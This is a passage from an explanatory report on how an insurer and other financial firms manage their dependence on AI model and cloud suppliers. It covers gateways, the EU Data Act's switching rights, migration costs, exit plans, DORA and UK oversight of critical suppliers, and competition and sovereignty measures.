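4. The filter translates the answer back piece by piece as it arrives and counts the tokens. The gateway records the cost.

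The filter translates everything through one common format, so PayPal needs only five converters for five formats, and one more for each format it adds. Translating directly from each of the five formats to every other would require 20.

In a test with about 2,260 requests a second, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took at most 11 milliseconds longer. The test used a simulated model with a fixed response time and did not measure the time taken to translate answers, so real delays may be longer. Even a delay ten times as long would hardly matter to someone waiting several seconds for an answer.

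If each application connected to suppliers directly, it would need its own keys and code for each of them, and PayPal could not easily see or limit its total spending. With the gateway, PayPal can change the supplier or region behind a model without changing the applications. PayPal is gradually replacing an earlier gateway with this one, without asking any team to rewrite its software. But Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway is a valuable target for attackers because it handles the credentials for every supplier.

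PayPal processes about 2,200 times as many tokens in a day as the insurer's files and summaries take up in a month. The insurer can get most of the benefit by keeping all its code for calling models in one small part of its program.

### What a common interface cannot carry over

A gateway makes it easy to send a request to another model, but the answer may be worse. Ben Kus, the technology chief of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers fit their software to one model and that a new one may behave differently.

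Some features exist at only one supplier. A common format may drop settings for caching or reasoning, so PayPal avoids a full translation where it can. For example, Google's Gemini attaches a signature to each request to use a tool and must get it back in the next message. Some programs discard the signature because they don't recognise it, which would break the conversation. PayPal's engineers solved this by storing the signature inside an identifier that the programs do return.

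Contracts, zero data retention, test results and discounts don't carry over to a new supplier either. The insurer's $290 bill, for example, depends on cached instructions, and another supplier may charge more for caching or store the text for a shorter time.

### Switching rights under the EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers a right to switch since September 12, 2025. It applies to services that give on-demand access to shared computing resources, wherever the supplier is based. This very probably includes a model sold through an API and a claims system that a vendor runs in the cloud.

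| Subject | What the customer can expect |
|---|---|
| Notice | At most two months |
| Transition | At most 30 days after the notice period, or up to seven months if the supplier shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible; the customer can extend it once |
| Help during the transition | Reasonable assistance, continued service and a high level of security |
| Data | Export of the customer's data, with at least 30 days after the transition to retrieve it, followed by deletion |
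| Switching charges | No more than the supplier's direct costs until January 12, 2027, and nothing from that date |

The ban on charges covers fees for transferring data out during a switch. It doesn't apply to ordinary service fees or penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a customer with a large spending commitment may still have to pay to leave. A supplier can also still pass on its transfer costs when a customer uses two services side by side over the long term.

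The right to export covers the customer's inputs and outputs and the related metadata, but not material protected by the supplier's or a third party's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The insurer could take its instructions, its training examples and any stored summaries. Under zero data retention, the supplier would hold very little to export, and the insurer should already have its own copies.

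The customer has no right to the model itself. The Act does not mention fine-tuned models, but a fine-tuned version of a closed model consists mostly of the developer's secret parameters, so the exclusion almost certainly applies. A customer might argue that it helped create the small set of changes produced by its own examples. Even if it won, those changes would be useless without the original model.

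Suppliers of basic infrastructure, such as rented processors, must take reasonable steps to help a departing customer get comparable results from the new service. Suppliers of software and models have a lighter duty to provide open interfaces and data in a machine-readable format. Neither duty guarantees that the insurer's summaries will be as good after it switches.

Some services built for a single customer are exempt from parts of these rules, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed further relief for certain older contracts. The insurer can stop using a pay-as-you-go API at any time, so the Act would help it most if it had a three-year contract with a claims-software vendor. Before signing such a contract, it should agree on any penalty for leaving early.

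### What a move would cost the insurer

Suppose the insurer decides to leave OpenAI for a supplier it has never used. The estimate below assumes that a programmer or compliance officer costs $570 a day and a claims handler $36 an hour.

| Task | Working days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the new API and rewriting the instructions | 7 | $3,390 |
| Retesting | 7.5 | $2,120 |
| Contract, data protection and security review | 6 | $3,420 |
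| Running both models for a month | 4.5 | $2,190 |
| Closing the old account and checking deletion | 1 | $570 |
| **Total** | **26** | **$11,690** |

The first task takes five days of the programmer's time, and handlers mark three rounds of 50 trial summaries. Retesting needs more files than it would for a new version from the same supplier, because models from different developers probably share fewer errors. About 590 files should be enough. The insurer already has marks for the old model because a handler checks ten summaries a day.

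During the month of parallel running, the insurer pays a second API bill of about $290, a handler checks ten of the new model's summaries a day, and the programmer has two days to fix problems. The contract review and the rewriting can happen at the same time, so the whole move takes about nine weeks. The programmer's time is the least certain part of the estimate. If the programmer's first task took a month instead of five days, which VentureBeat's survey suggests could well happen, the total cost would rise to about $20,800.

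Moving to the existing fallback would be much cheaper, at about $4,200, because the insurer has already signed the contract, adapted the instructions and marked 200 of the model's summaries. It would then need a new fallback, but it could look for one without a deadline.

A lower price alone can't justify the move for the insurer. A supplier that charged half as much would save it $1,740 a year, so the full migration would take almost seven years to pay for itself. But if the new model summarised one more file in every hundred correctly, the insurer would save $1,200 a month in handlers' time and recover the cost in ten months. At Airbnb's volume, halving the price of GPT-6.1 Sol would save almost $50,000 a month, so even a migration that cost twenty times as much would pay for itself in about five months.

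### An exit plan

EU rules on digital resilience require most insurers to have a documented and tested exit plan for any computer service that supports a critical or important function. Nightly summaries may not support such a function, because handlers can work without them. The insurer should record how it decided this, and a short exit plan is worth having even if the rules don't require one.

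The plan needs an owner who can spend the $11,690 without committee approval. The head of claims is a good choice, with the programmer as deputy. They should keep the instructions, test files, marks and training examples on the insurer's own systems, along with a note on why each instruction is there. The plan should also state what would prompt a move to another supplier.

| Trigger | What the owner does |
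|---|---|
| The supplier announces that it will retire the model | Tests the successor, and starts a move if it fails |
| New terms end zero data retention or processing in the EU | Switches to the fallback before the terms take effect, then starts a move |
| The insurer has had no access for five working days | Starts a move while the fallback does the work |
| Accuracy is still below 90% a month after the insurer complained | Tests other suppliers' models |
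| The price rises more than fivefold | Starts a move, because a supplier at the old price would repay the cost within a year |

Once a year, the insurer should rehearse leaving its main supplier. The outage drill doesn't cover this, because it only tests the switch to a fallback already in place. The programmer gets one day to connect a model from a third supplier, using invented claims files because the insurer has no contract with that supplier to protect real ones. Handlers mark 50 of the model's summaries. The owner asks the main supplier for an export of everything it holds and checks that the files open. Ten handlers also work for a day without summaries, which keeps up their skills and shows whether newer staff can manage without them.

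The rehearsal would cost about $920. The owner should time each step and then correct the $11,690 estimate for a real move. If the programmer needs four days to connect the third model, for example, a real move would probably cost more than estimated, and the price trigger should rise with the cost.

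## Overseeing suppliers on which a whole sector depends

The insurer's exit plan relies on another supplier having spare capacity. If hundreds of insurers rent the same model and it fails, they may all turn to the same few alternatives at once. A single customer can't prevent this and usually can't foresee it, so financial supervisors, competition authorities and governments have begun to act. So far, their measures cover cloud companies much better than model developers.

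### How sensible choices create a shared weakness

Suppose 100 insurers each rent an AI model from a different supplier, and each service works 99.5% of the time and fails independently of the others. Each insurer loses about 44 hours of service a year, but five or more are down at the same time for only about 1.4 hours a year. If all 100 switch to a single supplier with 99.9% availability, each loses less than 9 hours a year, so each has made a good choice, but they now all lose service at the same time.

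Failures are worse when they happen to many firms at once, because the firms compete for the same help. A fallback model may not have enough capacity for everyone, as some users suspected during the overlapping outages of September 2026. The supply of temporary claims handlers is also limited. And if a bank's payments stop, its customers can't turn to another bank that has the same problem.

Microsoft 365 failed on November 12, 2026. Within an hour, people in 74 countries and territories had reported problems (ABC News, *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage*, 2026). Microsoft blamed a fault in an earlier network upgrade that surfaced after a more recent change, and said two days later that it had restored all services. Almost all of Britain's NHS trusts had email outages, and some patients lost appointments and operations, including caesareans (Breese, *Microsoft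 Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*, 2026). The outage also disrupted trading in structured notes, investments that banks tailor to their clients, because the paperwork got stuck in outboxes (*Microsoft outage disrupts structured notes trading*, 2026).

Errors can spread in the same way as outages. Rickman found that one of Google's models played down women's injuries in care notes. If every insurer used a model that did this, a woman making a claim would be no better off with a different insurer, and supervisors who compared insurers' payments would see nothing unusual.

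Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of exam questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. Exam questions are unlike claims files, so the figure for missed injuries could be very different, but a second model won't necessarily catch the first one's mistakes.

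### How concentrated the markets are

The table compares shares of the cloud and model markets. The worldwide figures are the Synergy and Menlo Ventures estimates given earlier. The European figures come from *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026), and the British figure comes from *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* (National Technology News).

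| Market | Leading suppliers | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure worldwide, by spending, third quarter of 2026 | AWS 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 61% |
| Cloud in Europe, 2024 | The major American companies | 65%, against 15% for European ones |
| Cloud in the UK, by customers' spending | AWS and Microsoft | Up to 70% |
| Model APIs, by businesses' spending | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 95% |

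Kirkwood gives slightly different worldwide cloud shares (28%, 21% and 14%), but the total is almost the same.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. Worldwide, the three largest cloud providers contribute about 1,300, and the many small sellers add little. In the UK, AWS and Microsoft alone would contribute 2,450 if they split 70% of the market evenly. The total for the model market is almost 4,100 on Menlo's figures, though Menlo has invested in the market leader and may overstate its share.

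These figures measure spending and don't show how many insurers would stop work if one supplier failed. They also treat clouds and models as separate markets, although Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One insurer might buy from Anthropic, a second from AWS and a third from a claims-software vendor, and all three could unknowingly be using the same model running in the same data centre.

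### What EU rules ask of the insurer

Financial supervisors are in a better position to see such links, because they can make firms report their suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. It is the source of the testing and exit duties mentioned earlier. Much depends on whether a service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. For a rented model, the insurer has these main duties:

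1. Keep a register of all contracts for computer services and mark those that support a critical or important function. The supervisor collects this information every year.

2. Get certain terms into every such contract. They include where the supplier processes data, what level of service it promises, how the insurer gets its data back if the supplier goes bankrupt, and how either side can end the contract. For critical functions, the insurer also needs the right to inspect the supplier and a transition period when it leaves.

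3. Before signing a contract for a critical function, consider how easily it could replace the supplier and how much it already depends on that supplier for other work.

4. Have an exit strategy for every critical function.

5. Report major incidents to the supervisor. The first report is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after noticing it.

If the insurer decides that its nightly summaries don't support a critical function, it needs only the register entry and the basic terms, and a night without summaries is very unlikely to count as a major incident. A chatbot that took accident reports around the clock might well support a critical function, and the insurer would have to decide whether it does before launching it.

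Firms have to list subcontractors in the register only for services that support critical or important functions. If 100 insurers buy AI summaries as part of their claims software and classify the summaries as non-critical, supervisors will see contracts with a handful of software vendors and may never learn that the vendors all use the same model. A single insurer can't fix this for the whole sector, but it can record the model developer and the cloud platform in its own register.

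Suppliers cause a third of the ICT failures reported to supervisors, according to the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The figure covers all kinds of computer services, so it doesn't measure how reliable rented models are.

### Which suppliers the EU supervises

DORA also lets the EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. To choose these suppliers, the authorities started from firms' registers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The criteria include how heavily the financial system relies on a supplier, how easily firms could replace it and how much damage a disruption would do, according to PwC Legal.

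In November 2025, the authorities designated 19 companies. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle are on the list, along with IBM and SAP. The others are:

- the data-centre operators Equinix and InterXion,
- the telecoms companies Colt, Deutsche Telekom and Orange,
- the IT services companies Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA and Tata Consultancy Services, and
- Bloomberg, FIS and LSEG, which supply financial data and software.

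None of them is mainly a model developer, though several, including Google and Amazon, train their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing, but that will probably change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Their interest makes commercial sense, since a bank's board may find it easier to approve a supplier that supervisors already inspect.

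Each designated supplier has a lead overseer, which can demand information, carry out inspections and make recommendations. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. The overseer can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service. This threat is hard to believe for a large cloud platform, because making firms stop using it would do much the same damage as the outage the order was meant to prevent.

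Distance also limits oversight. EU regulators designated the European subsidiaries of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but many of the engineers who change the networks work in the United States. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control the regulators will have over the cloud companies.

### How the UK regime differs

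Britain began to oversee critical suppliers later than the EU. In 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability without more direct oversight (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament passed a law allowing this oversight in 2023, and the Treasury's first designations of critical suppliers took effect on July 13, 2026.

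| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers so far | 19 | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| Dedicated model developers | None | None |
| Main tool | Inspections and recommendations | Binding rules for suppliers |
| Who reports a supplier's failure to regulators | The financial firms it affects | The supplier as well |

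The British rules place more duties directly on suppliers. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists scenario tests, self-assessments, reviews by outside experts, and incident reports sent in stages to regulators and affected firms. The incident reports would be most useful to a small customer, which otherwise has to rely on a status page. According to the law firm Linklaters (*UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*), the designation process also looks more flexible than the EU's, because its deadlines are only indicative and suppliers get more time to respond.

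In both systems, financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers. An insurer can't excuse a failure by pointing out that regulators had inspected the cloud platform.

The UK has also been slow to designate model developers. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The July list covered only the cloud companies. From 2027, British firms will have to report more detail about the suppliers they rely on (Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*). This should make it easier to tell which developers belong on the list.

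The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the world's largest economies, has found similar gaps elsewhere. In November 2024, it named dependence on a few AI suppliers as one of the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. A second report, in October 2025, found that many authorities were still in the early stages of monitoring this dependence. They lacked common definitions and comparable data, and had trouble judging which AI services were critical. The report suggested indicators for authorities to track, though the board can't compel anyone to adopt them. Examples include how many suppliers firms use and how easily firms could replace them.

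### What competition authorities have found

Besides supervisors, who try to make large suppliers safer, competition authorities try to make it easier for customers to leave them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a 21-month investigation of cloud services on July 31, 2025. It found technical and commercial barriers to switching, and objected to Microsoft's licensing, which makes its software less attractive to run on rival clouds. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would let it set binding rules for their conduct. AWS and Microsoft replied that the findings ignored "clear evidence of robust competition", as quoted in BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe*.

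The CMA's board did only part of what the group had recommended. On March 31, 2026, it accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on data transfer fees and on making their services work better with others, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments launches Microsoft investigation*. It also announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, but not of either company's cloud. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes asks whether the authority is making too little use of its new powers. The November outage gives the board's choice some support, because the failure was in Microsoft's business software.

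On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest digital platforms. Neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the Commission relied on a market investigation instead. The thresholds suit social networks better than clouds, which sell mostly to companies. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* cites the two services' long-standing lead and the proprietary features that make them hard to leave, and adds that heavy investment in AI services is reinforcing both.

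The two companies have six months to comply or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Kirkwood explains that they will have to let users switch between software offered through their clouds and move their data continuously and in real time. Few of the Act's other duties fit cloud services, and the Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with the sector's problems. The Act also has no separate category for AI models, so a developer's own API may fall outside it.

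Amazon says it will challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft objects that the Commission has ignored Google Cloud, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*. Microsoft gains if its rival faces the same rules, but the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also calls for an investigation of Google Cloud. In *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, the institute gives the reason that Google can combine its cloud service with its strength in search, video and AI.

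In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI model developers: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received rights to a share of the developers' revenue, and some also had consultation or exclusivity rights. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change clouds, limit other firms' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Microsoft replied that its partnership had helped to create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and had encouraged investment across the industry.

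OpenAI now sells its models through all three large American clouds, so a customer can change clouds and keep its model. But a fault in one OpenAI model can also reach customers of all three clouds.

### What "sovereign" services change

Some governments want to depend less on foreign suppliers, and the US order of June 2026 that shut down Claude Fable 5 strengthened their case. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than chips. By July, the EU and the UK had responded with what *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) describes as a wave of measures to support their own technology industries.

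The main EU proposal is the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission announced its plans in April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. In 2025 the British government set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit to support domestic AI companies and research. Both efforts are small compared with the problem. Adshead puts the revenue gap at $2 trillion, and Britain's £500 million would cover less than a month of what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for computing power.

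Suppliers have responded with services they call "sovereign", a word with no fixed meaning. SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign AI* (2026) sensibly advises buyers to ask separately where the data is, who holds the keys, which model processes the data and who operates the system. The analysts also commissioned interviews with eleven senior technology buyers, too few to represent the market, and legal exposure was a prominent concern among them.

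| Element | What a sovereign service can change | What often stays foreign |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The service stores and processes data in Europe | The company that controls the data centre |
| Ownership | A European company runs the service | The cloud software, which it licenses from an American company |
| Staff | Only people in the EU can operate it | The engineers who write updates and repair serious faults |
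| Keys | The customer or a European company holds them | The operator's systems, where a model usually needs readable text |
| Model | A European or open-weight model answers requests | The chips, and often the developer of the next version |

Because of the American CLOUD Act, a buyer who changes only the first row gets little protection from a foreign government. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud also changes the staff. Bleu, the French service, changes the owners but still runs Microsoft's software. If Microsoft had to stop sending updates, Bleu could presumably continue for a while, with growing security risks.

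The case for domestic supply is strongest for services that a country can't do without, such as payments and hospitals. A government can't negotiate freely with another government that could switch them off. Domestic suppliers also keep skills in the country and give buyers an alternative if foreign prices rise.

The usual objection to domestic services is that they cost more and run weaker models, and Europe's developers do trail the American and Chinese leaders. For the insurer, weaker models would matter much more than higher prices. If a European service charged twice as much as OpenAI, the insurer would pay an extra $3,480 a year. If its model were right 88% of the time instead of 92%, the extra errors would cost $57,600 a year in handlers' time. A withdrawal like Fable 5's would cost the insurer about $20,500 if it had no fallback, so such withdrawals would have to happen almost three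 times a year to justify using the weaker model.

The comparison has a different result for a fallback, which the insurer would use only a few nights a year. The result could also change if a European model matched GPT-6.2 Sol on the insurer's own test set.

### Which failures each measure could have changed

Several recent failures make it possible to judge these measures by their likely effects. Another happened in London on October 20, 2026, when a power problem in a single Google Cloud zone disrupted banks, courts and websites. Neely (2026) notes in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* that the app and cards of Revolut, a financial company, were still partly down at 5 p.m. Its competitor Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank for such outages.

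| Measure | What it could have prevented or shortened | What it could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| DORA's duties on continuity and exit | The London outage, for firms with a working backup | The withdrawal of Fable 5, for firms without a tested fallback |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | Possibly the Microsoft outage, if an inspection had found the fault | The American order |
| Incident reports under the UK regime | Uncertainty during an outage | The outage itself |
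| Competition rules on switching | None of these failures directly | Any sudden failure |
| European location and staff | Some demands for data or orders to cut off a service | Power cuts, software faults and the withdrawal of an American model |
| An open-weight model on European-owned machines | The withdrawal of Fable 5 | Faults at the European host |

Oversight has the weakest record so far. Microsoft had been under EU oversight for almost a year when its network failed, and Google had been under the British regime for three months when its zone lost power. Nobody knows how many failures oversight has prevented, and both regimes are young, so these failures don't prove that it is useless. Inspectors can check only a small part of what a company like Microsoft changes each week, so they are more likely to achieve something by asking why one fault could reach so many customers at once and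 by requiring suppliers to introduce changes one region at a time.

Competition rules work too slowly to help during an outage. A firm can't move its systems to another supplier in an afternoon, even if switching fees are low. Over several years, easier switching could spread customers over more suppliers, so that an outage at one supplier would affect fewer customers.

None of the measures in the table deals well with an error that many firms' models share. DORA and the UK regime are about whether services keep running, and a model can overlook an injury while running normally. The Commission can test general-purpose models under the AI Act, but it is unlikely to test them on claims files. Insurers could run such tests themselves through their trade association. Suppose a model misses a particular kind of injury in one file out of 1,000. An insurer that checks ten summaries every working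 day would find this error about once every five months and would probably put it down to chance. Fifty insurers that pooled their results would find about ten a month. They would need to share only the model version and the type of error, so no claims file would have to leave any firm.
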